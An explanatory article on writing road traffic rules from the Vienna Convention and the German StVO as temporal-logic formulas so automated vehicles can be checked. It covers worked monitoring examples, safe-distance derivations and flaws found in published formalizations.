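# Writing traffic codes in temporal logic so that automated vehicles can be checked against them

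## What a traffic code says and what a temporal-logic formula says

Computer scientists, often working with lawyers, formalize traffic rules by rewriting provisions of road traffic law as logical formulas, so that a program can check whether a vehicle has complied with them. This research began around 2013 and has grown with automated driving, because a manufacturer that puts a driverless car on the road has to show that it obeys the same rules as human drivers. Most of the work uses temporal logic, a family of formal languages for statements about the order and timing of events. The provisions come mainly from the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic (the Vienna Convention) and the German road traffic regulations (Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung, or StVO), but also from British, Chinese and other codes. The literature calls the automated vehicle being checked the "ego vehicle".

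Traffic codes are hard to translate into temporal logic because they give people general instructions and leave courts to settle doubtful cases afterwards, but a formula has to yield a verdict for every recorded drive without further human judgment.

### Treaty, national code, court ruling

Many countries base their national traffic codes on the Vienna Convention. The status list in the United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic* shows 91 parties. Germany ratified in 1978 and the United Kingdom in 2018, but China, Japan and the United States are not on the list. Rules differ even among the parties, because a state may join with reservations. Norway declined to be bound by two paragraphs on giving way. Finland reserved the right to let cyclists and moped riders overtake other vehicles on the right. It also requires drivers coming out of a path or a property to give way to all traffic, including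 pedestrians, whereas the Convention mentions only vehicles. A formula taken from the Convention alone would therefore give wrong verdicts in Finland.

The Convention also lets national law define some of its terms. Its first article, in the version published by the Dutch government's legal portal, Overheid.nl (2022), defines a built-up area as one with signposted entries and exits, "or otherwise defined in domestic legislation". The national code sits below the treaty, and court rulings and legal commentaries explain how the code applies to particular situations. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) lists the legal basis of nine rules for German motorways. All nine are based on the StVO, two also cite the Convention, and six need a commentary on the StVO to fill in what the code leaves open.

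Maierhofer and colleagues argue that the code leaves so much open because courts must be able to decide cases in which nobody measured anything. A witness can testify that one car was close behind another, but can hardly testify that the gap was 18 metres. Automated vehicles record the traffic around them, so Maierhofer and colleagues consider precise rules sensible for these vehicles. But general wording also lets a court allow for ice, darkness or a confused pedestrian, which courts would still need to do even with better recordings.

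Under the Convention, a driver who must give way may not continue if doing so "might compel" other drivers to change direction or speed "abruptly". The definition doesn't specify how much deceleration counts as abrupt or how likely the effect must be. Other definitions depend on the driver's purpose. A vehicle is "standing" if it stops for the time needed to let passengers in or out or to load goods, and "parked" if it stops for most other reasons, so two vehicles with identical positions and speeds can fall under different rules.

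### What binds an automated vehicle to the code

Article 8(1) of the Convention requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, and Article 1 defines a driver as a person. Without an amendment, a self-driving car would have violated the treaty however well it drove. The parties therefore added Article 34bis, which they accepted in January 2022 and which took effect that July. The text in the UK government's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and New Article 34 bis* (2021) treats the driver requirement as satisfied while the vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with domestic technical regulations, any applicable international instrument on vehicles and their equipment, and domestic legislation governing operation. The article applies only within the state whose domestic rules the system meets.

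Article 34bis does not change the rules for how a vehicle has to drive, such as those on distance, priority and overtaking. According to an explanatory note on the amendment in Hankeikkuna (2021), a Finnish government project register, the approach "respects the Convention's substantive requirements". An automated vehicle crossing from Germany into France still has to meet a different national code. National law can also add duties. Germany, for example, requires a driverless vehicle to put itself into a minimal-risk state if it could proceed only by breaking a rule.

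Manufacturers have a similar duty under vehicle approval rules. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, which it originally allowed only in passenger cars at up to 60 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. According to the summary on Lexploria, a legal database, the active system performs the driving task instead of the driver and has to manage all situations. The regulation requires the system to follow the traffic rules of the country where it is operating, and the European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 sets the same requirement for fully automated vehicles.

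A broader UN regime is close to taking effect. In June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body that writes technical rules for vehicles, approved the first global rules for fully automated driving systems. Manufacturers will have to demonstrate compliance with traffic rules, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The forum adopted the same text under two treaties, according to an AFP report in The Korea Herald, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* (2026). Parties to the first, a 1958 agreement, recognize one another's approvals. The second, a 1998 agreement under which the United States, Canada and China voted, does not provide for such recognition. Each party to it runs its own national process to adopt all or part of the text, as described in *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA,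 the US road safety regulator. As of October 2026 the 1958 version is not yet in force. In a notice issued on 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object, and the draft, numbered 185, fails only if more than a fifth of them do.

Japan's delegate, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March 2026 that both versions of the text rely less on driving tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe) and monitoring in service, according to the session reports on GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Manufacturers thus have a duty to obey traffic rules but no fixed procedure for checking whether a vehicle obeyed them. A formula and a program that evaluates it could supply part of the evidence for a safety case. It is not yet clear whether authorities will accept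 it; GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), which is meant to advise on evidence, was still a draft awaiting restructuring after the spring workshops.

### Traces, predicates and operators

A monitor is a program that evaluates a formula on a trace, a time-ordered record of what was true of the ego vehicle and its surroundings at each step, for instance once a second. The entries are predicates, statements about the scene that are true or false at each moment, such as "the light is red" or "the ego vehicle is in the same lane as vehicle 7". The Boolean connectives ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or") and → ("implies") combine predicates. Maierhofer and colleagues use the standard definition of "a implies b" as "not a, or b", so an implication is false only when a is true and b is false.

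Unlike connectives, which describe a single moment, temporal operators link moments. The table gives the condition under which each temporal operator is true at step i of a trace. The first four make up ordinary linear temporal logic (LTL), and the last three refer to earlier steps.

| Operator | Name | True at step i when |
|---|---|---|
| G φ | always | φ is true at i and at every later step |
| F φ | eventually | φ is true at i or at some later step |
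| X φ | next | φ is true at step i + 1 |
| φ U ψ | until | ψ is true at i or some later step j, and φ is true at every step from i up to the one before j |
| O φ | once | φ is true at i or at some earlier step |
| P φ | previously | φ is true at step i − 1 |
| φ S ψ | since | ψ is true at i or some earlier step j, and φ is true at every step after j up to and including i |

The survey *Formal Methods to Comply with Rules of the Road in Autonomous Driving* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) gives the example G(por → (sd U pos)), where *por* stands for "pedestrian on the road", *sd* for "the ego vehicle slows down" and *pos* for "pedestrian on the sidewalk". The formula means that whenever a pedestrian is on the road, the ego vehicle must keep slowing down until the pedestrian reaches the sidewalk. Traffic rules typically take this form, with a premise that states when the rule applies,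 a conclusion that states what it then requires, and an "always" operator (G) in front that applies the rule at every step.

LTL can express the order of events but not the time between them. A car that reacts to a hazard after a minute satisfies "eventually brakes" just as well as one that reacts within a second. Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds time limits by attaching an interval, counted from the current moment, to the operators. In the survey's example, sd U[0,5] stop requires the vehicle to slow down and come to a complete stop within five seconds. Intervals can also cover the past. Maierhofer and colleagues excuse a short following distance just after another car has cut in, using the condition O[0,tc](cut_in ∧ P ¬cut_in). This holds if a cut-in began within the last tc seconds, meaning that it was under way at some step in that interval but not at the step before.

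Signal temporal logic (STL) keeps the timed operators and applies them to real-valued signals such as speed or distance. Mehdipour and colleagues found that STL was the preferred logic for traffic rules in the literature they reviewed, largely because it can also give a number, called the robustness, that measures how well a trace satisfies a formula.

### A red light and a speed limit, checked by hand

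Take a simplified red-light rule with two predicates. *Red* is true when the light facing the ego vehicle is red, and *before* is true as long as the vehicle has not passed the stop line. The rule is

G((red ∧ before) → (before U ¬red))

or, in words: at every step, if the light is red and the vehicle is before the line, it stays before the line until the light is no longer red. Here is a trace of six steps.

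| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | no | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| before | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

The "always" requires the implication to hold at every step. At step 0 the light is not red, so the premise is false and the implication is true. At step 1 the premise is true. The light stops being red at step 4, and the vehicle is before the line at steps 1, 2 and 3, so the "until" holds. The "until" also holds at steps 2 and 3 for the same reason. At steps 4 and 5 the premise is false again. The implication is true at all six steps, so the vehicle kept the rule.

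Now suppose that the vehicle passes the line at step 3, so that *before* turns to "no" two steps early. The "until" fails at step 1 because the vehicle should still have been before the line at step 3, and the verdict for the whole trace becomes false. The implication also fails at step 2, but it is true at step 3, when the offence happens, because the vehicle is no longer before the line, which makes the premise false. A monitor meant to report *when* a vehicle broke a rule has to account for this difference between the time of the offence and the steps at which the formula fails.

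A speed limit suits STL better. Mehdipour and colleagues write it as G[0,T](v(t) < vmax), where v(t) is the speed at time t and T the length of the drive. For a single comparison the robustness is the margin, vmax − v(t). "Not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values and "or" the larger, "always" takes the smallest value over time and "eventually" the largest. With a limit of 50 km/h:

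| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| speed (km/h) | 46 | 48 | 49 | 47 | 44 | 45 |
| margin (km/h) | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 5 |

The robustness of the trace is +1 because the vehicle's highest speed was 1 km/h below the limit. Had it reached 53 km/h at step 2, the robustness would have been −3, even if the other five speeds were unchanged. This number is more useful than a pass-or-fail result for rules that are matters of degree, such as the duty to keep a "sufficient" distance, an example mentioned in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025). But the robustness of an "always" formula depends only on the worst moment, so one second at 53 km/h and ten minutes at 53 km/h both score −3, though a court might well treat them differently. A vehicle travelling at exactly 50 km/h also scores zero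 and fails the strict inequality, although it has not exceeded the limit.

### Rules that never applied, recordings that end too soon

If every light on a drive is green, *red* is never true, so the premise of the red-light rule never holds and the monitor reports that the vehicle kept the rule. This result is logically correct, but it is worthless as evidence of lawful driving and can inflate the compliance rate. Suppose that a monitor checks 1,000 recordings, that a rule's premise occurs in ten of them, and that the vehicle breaks the rule in five of those ten. The compliance rate is 99.5%, even though the vehicle broke the rule in half of the recordings in which it applied. A compliance rate means little without the number of cases in which the rule applied.

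Robustness can make this worse. For example, a rule might require cars within 50 metres of a school to stay below 30 km/h. If a car passes 500 metres away at 100 km/h, the premise is false by 450 metres and the conclusion is false by 70 km/h. An implication holds if its premise is false or its conclusion is true, so its robustness is the larger of +450 and −70, and the car appears to satisfy the rule by a wide margin. This calculation also compares metres with kilometres per hour, which is meaningless unless the two are first put on a common scale.

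A monitor can also give the wrong verdict because the recording ends too early. If the lawful red-light trace is cut off after step 3, while the vehicle is still waiting, the light is red at every step from step 1 onwards. "Before until not red" is then false under the definition in the table, and the monitor reports a violation even though the car is waiting correctly. "Eventually" can fail in the same way, since the awaited event may occur one second after the last entry. "Always" can produce the opposite error, since a car that has stayed below the speed limit so far counts as having obeyed it, even if it would have broken the limit a moment later.

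LTL is hard to apply to recorded drives because it was made for executions that never end, as Mehdipour and colleagues note, and every recording ends. A single violation proves an "always" formula false, but no finite recording can prove it true. An "eventually" formula can be proved true by a finite recording, but not false. Maierhofer and colleagues use the convention that an operator without an interval runs to the end of the trace. Other monitors return "undecided" as a third verdict. One can also weaken "until" so that it holds if the vehicle is still before the line when the recording stops. Time limits help where the law allows them, because "within five seconds" can be decided as soon as five seconds have passed. These choices give different verdicts on the same truncated drives, so violation counts from two studies are comparable only if both treated the end of the trace in the same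 way.

### Codification and concretization

The red-light formula is logically complete, but a program can't evaluate it because *red* and *before* aren't defined in terms of anything a vehicle measures. Whether a vehicle has passed the stop line, for example, could depend on its front bumper or its front wheels, and on the near or far edge of the paint. Rizaldi and colleagues distinguish two steps. Codification is writing the logical structure with such predicates still undefined, and concretization is defining them in measurable quantities such as position, speed and acceleration. The distinction matters because the steps require different skills and fail in different ways. A mistake in codification misreads the legal sentence, for instance by attaching an exception to the wrong clause. A questionable concretization can preserve the sentence's structure and still find the wrong driver in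 violation. Mehdipour and colleagues cite a small case in which "vehicle i accelerates" becomes "vehicle i accelerates at more than a_lim", a threshold that the law did not supply.

Even a predicate as plain as "in the same lane" involves a choice. The Convention defines a lane as a strip of carriageway wide enough for one moving line of motor vehicles other than motorcycles, whether or not markings show it. Software needs a map, and most work in this field builds the map from lanelets, which are short drivable road segments whose left and right boundaries are chains of straight lines. In the version of Maierhofer and colleagues, every lanelet has a type, such as main carriageway, access ramp or shoulder, and its boundaries carry the type of marking. A lane is a lanelet together with the chain of its predecessors and successors. A vehicle occupies every lanelet that its outline overlaps,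 and two vehicles are in the same lane if they have at least one lane in common. A car straddling a line is therefore in two lanes and counts as "in the same lane" as traffic in both. This reading is defensible, and cautious for keeping a safe distance, but it is an engineer's choice and does not come from the StVO.

Maierhofer and colleagues try to have such choices reviewed by lawyers early. They first extract the relevant provisions from the code, rulings and commentaries. They then restate each rule as a precise sentence in ordinary language, including the situation in which it applies, and split provisions that contain several rules. For example, § 4(1) StVO covers both the distance between vehicles and when a driver may brake. Finally, they pick out the predicates and assemble the formula. Lawyers can read the intermediate sentences and object to them, which few could do with the formula.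 However, this review can miss the numerical thresholds inside the predicates, because lawyers can approve a sentence about braking "abruptly" before anyone has chosen the number.

### Judging a recording and constraining a plan

A finished formula has two main uses. A monitor can check a drive against it afterwards, as in the examples above. A motion planner, the software that computes where the vehicle will go over the next few seconds, can use it to restrict what the vehicle does. The monitor's check does not depend on how the vehicle arrived at its motion. Maierhofer and colleagues stress that their evaluation is independent of the planner, and they were able to try it on recordings of more than 2,500 ordinary vehicles.

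In planning, the rule becomes part of the computation. Manas and colleagues describe the direct approach, in which a rule expressible as an inequality, such as a following distance of at least d_min, enters the planner's optimization as a constraint, so the planner cannot produce a plan that violates it. A rule that may give way under certain conditions enters as a penalty, so the planner breaks it only when the alternatives incur larger penalties. STL robustness is convenient here because it gives the planner a number to maximize, whereas a bare "false" provides little guidance. A middle option is to let the planner propose a motion as usual and have a monitor check it before the vehicle carries it out.

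A formula can be easier to check after a drive than to obey during it. One of the motorway rules forbids the ego vehicle to move into the right-hand lane when a vehicle ahead on the access ramp is about to join the carriageway. Maierhofer and colleagues define "about to join" as being on the ramp now and, using the "eventually" operator, on the main carriageway at some later step. A monitor can check the later steps of a recording to determine whether the vehicle joined. A planner has to predict what the other driver will do, and if the prediction is wrong, a plan that satisfied the formula under that prediction can violate it a few seconds later.

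## 2013 to 2017: the first formulas and machine-checked definitions

### Statutes as logic programs

Computer scientists translated other legislation into logic long before they tried traffic codes. In 1986 Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and four colleagues published the British Nationality Act as a program in Prolog, a language in which programs consist of logical rules. Each rule was a Horn clause, which has a single conclusion and a list of conditions that together establish it. In a simplified example, a person is a citizen if the person was born in the country and has a parent who is a citizen. Prolog determines whether someone is a citizen by working backwards through such rules until it reaches known facts. In 1987 another group did the same for the British legislation on Supplementary Benefit. In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (2017),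 Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues saw no later breakthrough in the formalization of law as large as the Nationality Act program.

A nationality statute suits Horn clauses because many of its basic concepts, such as place of birth, are facts that an official can look up. The basic concepts of a traffic rule include "overtaking" and "safe distance", but a vehicle's data recorder contains positions, speeds and accelerations instead. Most of the work between 2013 and 2017 therefore went into concretization, which means defining the rules' concepts in terms of such measurements.

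### Ten motorway rules from the Vienna Convention

In *Highly Automated Driving on Highways Based on Legal Safety*, Vanholme, Gruyer and colleagues (2013) proposed designing a driving system around traffic rules, so that it could share the motorway with human drivers without new equipment on other vehicles or on the road. The concept comes from Vanholme's French doctoral thesis of the same title (2012), which restates the articles of the Vienna Convention that matter on motorways as ten short rules.

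In this design, the rules both limit what the ego vehicle may do and help the system to predict other drivers. The planner computes speed profiles that keep to the speed limit and allow for the vehicle ahead and possible obstacles beyond the range of the sensors, so the rules in effect become inequalities on speed and distance. Prediction is easier because a driver who keeps the rules has fewer possible manoeuvres in the next few seconds. Vanholme argues that no collision would result from drivers' decisions on a motorway if everyone kept the rules. Since not everyone does, the system also drives defensively. If a slower car signals towards the ego vehicle's lane, the system assumes that the car will move over, even though that car ought to give way. The system cannot expect every slower car to swerve without warning, because it could then never overtake.

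Vanholme implemented the planner in simulators and test vehicles. Each decision took less than 1 millisecond on a PC and less than 25 milliseconds on an automotive control unit. But the rules were part of the planner, and the thesis did not provide a separate formula that an outsider could use to check whether a drive followed them.

The ten rules are also simplified. In the treaty text published by the United Nations, Article 7 requires road users to avoid behaviour likely to endanger or obstruct traffic, endanger persons or damage property. Vanholme's version mentions only damage to infrastructure and to other traffic participants. Article 10 requires drivers to keep near the edge of the carriageway as far as circumstances permit, but Vanholme's version requires them to use the rightmost lane "if possible, except for overtaking". The next group of researchers formalized these paraphrases,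 so their formulas left out whatever the paraphrases had omitted.

### Five rules in higher-order logic

In *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles* (2015), Rizaldi and Althoff wrote five traffic rules as formulas to settle who is responsible when automated vehicles collide. They argued that if a manufacturer could prove that its vehicle always obeyed the traffic rules, nobody could hold the vehicle responsible for a collision. Such a proof requires rules precise enough that a procedure can always decide from a recording of the vehicle whether it obeyed them.

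This aim led Rizaldi and Althoff to reject Horn clauses, because a clause about the rightmost lane would have to take "rightmost lane" and "overtaking" as given, and they wanted to define both from positions, orientations, speeds and accelerations. They also considered deontic logic, which has operators for obligation and permission that correspond to "must" and "may" in legal texts. Lambèr Royakkers had used an extended deontic logic to handle conflicting speed limits in the Dutch traffic regulations of 1990. But Rizaldi and Althoff thought deontic logic was better suited to proving that a legal conclusion follows from legal facts than to specifying how a vehicle should behave. The drawback of omitting it is that a formula that is only true or false of a drive cannot distinguish what the law requires from what it only allows.

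They chose higher-order logic, in which variables can stand for functions and sets as well as individual objects. A trajectory can then be a function from time to position, and the area a vehicle covers can be a set of points. They worked in Isabelle, a proof assistant in which a person writes definitions and proofs and the program checks every step of the reasoning.

The recording is a "hybrid trace", a finite list that alternates between continuous and discrete events. A continuous event has a duration and describes how position, orientation, speed and acceleration change during that time. A discrete event takes no time and updates a value that changes in jumps, namely the set of lanes the vehicle occupies or the state of its brake lights. A drive contains infinitely many instants but only finitely many events, so a procedure can check the events one at a time, from first to last.

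The five formulas all have the form "at every time in the trace, P", with a different condition P for each rule.

| Article | Rule in words | Condition P | Missing from P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Avoid damage to infrastructure and other road users | The ego vehicle's area overlaps neither a road boundary nor another road user | Danger or obstruction without contact |
| 10 | Drive in the rightmost lane if possible, except for overtaking | Outside overtaking intervals, the ego vehicle occupies only the rightmost free lane | Lanes blocked by something other than traffic |
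| 13 | Adapt speed to road, weather, signs and other vehicles | Speed is below the limit for the current road segment | Road surface, weather, visibility |
| 13 | Keep a distance that avoids a collision in an emergency brake | A positive gap remains once both vehicles have stopped | Reaction time, unequal brakes |
| 17 | Brake only for safety reasons and show it with brake lights | If acceleration is negative, the brake lights are on | The reason for braking |

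Rizaldi and Althoff's simple definition of "damage" changes the meaning of the rule. They take a vehicle's outline as a set of points, rotate and shift it to the vehicle's recorded position, and call the result its occupancy. The vehicle causes damage if its occupancy intersects another vehicle's occupancy or either road boundary. This is easy to compute, but it doesn't distinguish the vehicle that causes a collision from the one that is hit. If a car drives into the back of another waiting at the end of a queue, both have broken the rule, but a driver who forces someone else into the crash barrier without touching them has not. These cases matter most for a method intended to settle liability, and Article 7 itself handles them better because it refers to the road user's behaviour.

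"Rightmost lane" means the rightmost lane that currently has room for the ego vehicle. A lane has room if no other road user is in the strip formed by projecting the ego vehicle sideways onto that lane. The exception for overtaking keeps a car that is passing a line of lorries from having to pull into every gap as soon as it is level with one. An overtaking interval begins when the ego vehicle, with another road user in front of it, first touches the line between its lane and the next lane to the left. It ends when the ego vehicle is completely back in its original lane and that other road user is behind it.

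The definition of the overtaking interval depends on how the manoeuvre ends, which produces odd results. A driver who passes one lorry, stays in the left lane for ten minutes and then returns counts as overtaking the whole time, and so has kept the rule. A driver who pulls out, sees that there isn't enough room and drops back behind the lorry never completes an overtaking interval, so pulling out counts as a violation. It also counts as a violation if the recording stops while the car is still alongside the lorry.

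The printed formula also mistakenly uses "or" where it should use "and". According to the text, the lane rule does not bind priority vehicles or vehicles that are overtaking, but the formula applies it to any vehicle that is "not a priority car *or* not overtaking". An ordinary car always meets this condition because it is not a priority car, so it would have to stay in the rightmost free lane even while overtaking.

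The formulas for the speed and braking rules leave out the parts that depend on judgment. Rizaldi and Althoff found "visibility" hard to define and hoped that future roadside systems would send vehicles a speed limit that already allowed for it. They called "safety reasons" very abstract and suggested that predictions of what other traffic could do might one day define the phrase. The remaining half of the braking rule is stricter than the law in requiring brake lights whenever acceleration is negative, even if the driver has only lifted a foot from the accelerator.

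### Deriving a safe distance

In this work, mathematics helped most with the distance rule. Article 13, as paraphrased, states the purpose of the distance, which is to avoid a collision if the vehicle ahead brakes hard, but gives no figure in metres. In *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules* (2016), Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff call this a descriptive definition and derive a prescriptive one from it, an expression that can be compared with a measured gap.

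Let the ego vehicle travel at speed v_e behind another vehicle with speed v_o, and let d be the gap between the ego vehicle's front and the other vehicle's rear. Their maximum decelerations are b_e and b_o, in m/s². The other vehicle starts braking fully at time 0. The ego vehicle continues at constant speed during its reaction time δ and then brakes fully too.

A vehicle that brakes from speed v at a constant rate b stops after v/b seconds and covers v²/(2b) metres in that time. Measured from its present position, the ego vehicle therefore stops after v_e·δ + v_e²/(2b_e) metres. The other vehicle starts d metres further on and stops v_o²/(2b_o) metres beyond that point. The ego vehicle stops behind the other vehicle if

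d > v_e·δ + v_e²/(2b_e) − v_o²/(2b_o)

Suppose the ego vehicle drives at 16.7 m/s (60 km/h) behind a car at 11.1 m/s (40 km/h), both can brake at 8 m/s², and the reaction time is one second. The ego vehicle needs 16.7 + 17.4 = 34.1 metres to stop and the other car needs 7.7, so the gap must exceed 26.4 metres.

Rizaldi and Althoff had used a cruder version in 2015, which assumed equal braking and no reaction time. They computed both vehicles' positions at the moment the later one stops, but used the formula for a braking vehicle throughout. That formula makes the vehicle that stopped first roll backwards. The resulting distance is too long, and for a stationary car ahead it is exactly twice the braking distance. In 2016 Rizaldi and colleagues corrected the model by holding each vehicle in place once it has stopped.

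Comparing the stopping positions is still not enough if the ego vehicle has the better brakes. For example, an ego vehicle at 24 m/s brakes at 8 m/s² with no reaction time, while a car six metres ahead at 16 m/s brakes at only 4 m/s². The ego vehicle would stop after 36 metres, short of the other car's stopping position at 6 + 32 = 38 metres. But after one second, the front of the ego vehicle and the rear of the other car are both at 20 metres, so they collide while still moving. Comparing stopping positions misses this collision because the calculated position curves cross again later, as if the ego vehicle had passed through the other car and back.

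To exclude this, one has to find the smallest gap during braking. With no reaction time, the gap at time t is d − (v_e − v_o)t + ½(b_e − b_o)t². It is smallest at t = (v_e − v_o)/(b_e − b_o), when the speeds are equal, and it stays positive there if

d > (v_e − v_o)² / (2(b_e − b_o))

In the example, this gives 8 metres, while comparing the stopping positions gives 4. The condition matters only if the ego vehicle is faster, brakes harder and stops sooner than the other vehicle. Otherwise, comparing the stopping positions is enough.

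Rizaldi and colleagues added the reaction time in 2017. The same argument then starts at time δ instead of time 0. By then the other vehicle has slowed to v_o − b_o·δ, if it is still moving, and the gap has changed by v_o·δ − ½b_o·δ² − v_e·δ. Inserting these values gives the general condition:

d > (v_e − v_o + b_o·δ)² / (2(b_e − b_o)) + v_e·δ − v_o·δ + ½b_o·δ²

The proof needs five cases instead of the three in the 2016 version, because the ego vehicle may now hit the other vehicle before starting to brake.

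Isabelle checked both derivations. The program that applies the conditions is sound (if it returns "safe", there is no collision in the model) and complete (if there is no collision, it returns "safe"). Traffic engineers had compared stopping positions since at least 1981, but most assumed that both vehicles brake equally hard and so missed collisions that happen during braking. Rizaldi and colleagues proved the same expression that a verified cruise controller from 2011 had taken as an axiom.

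### Results on a Californian motorway

Rizaldi and colleagues ran several versions of the program on recordings of 45 minutes of traffic on a five-lane, 640-metre stretch of US Highway 101. The recordings contain 3,915,006 data points, which give each vehicle's position and speed every tenth of a second. They do not include braking capacity, so the researchers calculated it from typical values for tyre grip on dry roads, taken from accident reconstruction. This gave braking capacities of 7.84 m/s² for cars, 7.35 m/s² for motorcycles and 6.86 m/s² for lorries and buses. The researchers set the reaction time to zero.

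| Program | Assumed measurement uncertainty | Safe data points | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| General method for finding where the curves meet | none | 99.74% | 1,068 s |
| Distance conditions, exact fractions | none | 99.74% | 169 s |
| Distance conditions, intervals | 1/128 | 99.05% | 353 s |
| Distance conditions, intervals | 1/32 | 97.48% | 324 s |
| Distance conditions, intervals | 1/8 | 90.92% | 324 s |

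The exact programs give the same results, as the proofs guarantee. The roughly 10,000 data points that failed are moments at which a collision would have been certain if both vehicles had braked as hard as they could, not actual collisions. The interval versions allow for measurement error by computing with ranges instead of single values. They remain sound but are no longer complete, so a negative result may mean only that the ranges were too wide to decide.

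The paper concludes that each driver, treated as an automated vehicle with zero reaction time, kept the rule at least 90% of the time. But the data came from human drivers, who do have a reaction time. With zero reaction time, equal speeds and equal brakes, the required distance is zero, so two cars travelling at 100 km/h one metre apart would pass. A reaction time of one second would require almost 28 metres. The high percentages therefore do not show that the drivers on Highway 101 kept a lawful distance.

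### The overtaking paragraph of the StVO

In their 2017 study, Rizaldi and colleagues moved from the treaty to the German code and added two lawyers from the University of Würzburg as co-authors. They chose § 5(4) StVO because they thought its difficulties were typical. In their English version, a driver who changes to the left lane to overtake must not endanger any following road user, must return to the right lane as soon as possible, and must not obstruct the road user being overtaken.

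The legal analysis, which draws on commentaries and two court decisions, narrows these phrases. A driver may not overtake if this could endanger a following vehicle in any way. But the driver may pull out even if the vehicle behind has to slow down, as long as it can do so safely and will not hit the overtaking car. On returning to the right lane, the driver must not force others to brake and must leave a safe distance. No fixed distance applies; it is safe if the vehicle behind could stop in time after an unexpected emergency brake, which depends on the road surface, both speeds and, for human drivers, the reaction time. The ban on obstructing the overtaken vehicle has the same meaning.

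The formulas refer to four moments. At t1 the ego vehicle first touches the lane divider, and at t2 it is completely in the left lane. It touches the divider again at t3 and is completely back in its original lane at t4. The 2015 definition had only the first and last of these, so it could not separate pulling out from returning. Each sentence becomes one LTL formula:

| Duty | Formula | When the left-hand predicate is true |
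|---|---|---|
| Do not endanger following traffic | G(begin-overtaking → sd-rear) | From t1 until t2 |
| Return as soon as possible | G(merging ↔ safe-to-return) | At t3 |
| Do not obstruct the overtaken vehicle | G(finish-overtaking → sd-rear) | From t3 until t4 |

The symbol ↔ means "if and only if". *Sd-rear* stands for a safe distance to the vehicle behind, and *safe-to-return* stands for enough distance to merge into the original lane. Both use the distance program with the roles exchanged, because the ego vehicle is now in front.

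To find the four moments, a program must work out which lane the vehicle is in. Rizaldi and colleagues model lanes as lanelets whose boundaries always run forward along one axis, which simplifies the geometry but excludes 90-degree bends. To test whether a point lies in a lanelet, the program finds the boundary segments to its left and right and checks the direction of rotation from the point to the ends of each segment. For the point to be inside, one direction must be clockwise and the other anticlockwise. The program represents a whole vehicle as a rectangle, tests all four corners and checks that no edge crosses a boundary. It returns the lane containing the rectangle, the boundaries the rectangle crosses, or "outside".

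The lane-change theorem guarantees that if the program reports a move from lane n to lane n + 1 with times t1 and t2, then the vehicle was in lane n at every step before t1, on the boundary from t1 until t2, and in lane n + 1 at t2. Unlike the distance result, this guarantee is one-way. It does not rule out missed lane changes, so a program that never reported anything would also satisfy it.

The definitions also have gaps that the theorems don't address. The detector, as described, looks for a move to the left and back but does not check whether the ego vehicle passed anyone, a condition that the 2015 definition included. The meaning of *sd-rear* is also inconsistent. The list of predicates describes it as a safe distance to the rear vehicle "on all lanes", but the later definition measures the distance to the vehicle in the left lane. Under that definition, the formula that should protect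 the overtaken driver in the right lane measures the distance to a different vehicle.

### "As soon as possible" on a trace

Isabelle translated the definitions into a Standard ML program, which Rizaldi and colleagues tested on one simulated manoeuvre. The ego vehicle starts at 60 km/h behind a car at 40 km/h, while a third car follows in the left lane, also at 60 km/h. The ego vehicle pulls out after 0.8 seconds, starts to return at 7.3 seconds and is back in its lane at 8.4 seconds. According to the program, the manoeuvre satisfied the formulas on endangerment and obstruction but not the one on returning.

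That formula fails for a reason that has little to do with the manoeuvre. *Merging* is true for an instant, when the vehicle touches the divider on its way back. *Safe-to-return* describes a state that normally lasts, because the gap to a slower car keeps growing. Here is a driver who starts to return at the first safe step:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe-to-return | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
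| merging | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
| merging ↔ safe-to-return | true | true | true | false | false | false |

This driver could not have returned sooner, but the formula is false from step 3 onwards. It could be true only if returning became unsafe again immediately after the driver began to return. "Merging if and only if safe to return" therefore does not capture "as soon as possible" in ordinary overtaking.

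Rizaldi and colleagues traced the failure to the half of the formula in which *safe-to-return* implies *merging*. Without that half, the formula becomes G(merging → safe-to-return), which the simulated manoeuvre satisfies. But this weaker formula only forbids returning too early. It no longer requires the driver to return, so a driver who never leaves the left lane satisfies it.

They also mention that STL could relax the requirement by allowing a certain time for the return. A time limit alone wouldn't repair the formula, because *safe-to-return* is still true long after the vehicle has returned, when no further merging will follow. The duty has to end once the driver has begun to return. With a predicate *out* that is true from t2 up to and including t3, one could write

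G((out ∧ safe-to-return) → F[0,c] merging)

and keep the weaker formula alongside it. A driver who is still in the left lane when it becomes safe to return then has c seconds to begin. The StVO does not specify c. A short gap between two lorries, safe for half a second, would also trigger the duty. The Convention is more lenient here: Article 11(5), in the text published by the United Nations, lets a driver who would soon have to overtake again stay in the overtaking lane, provided that this does not unduly inconvenience faster drivers coming up from behind.

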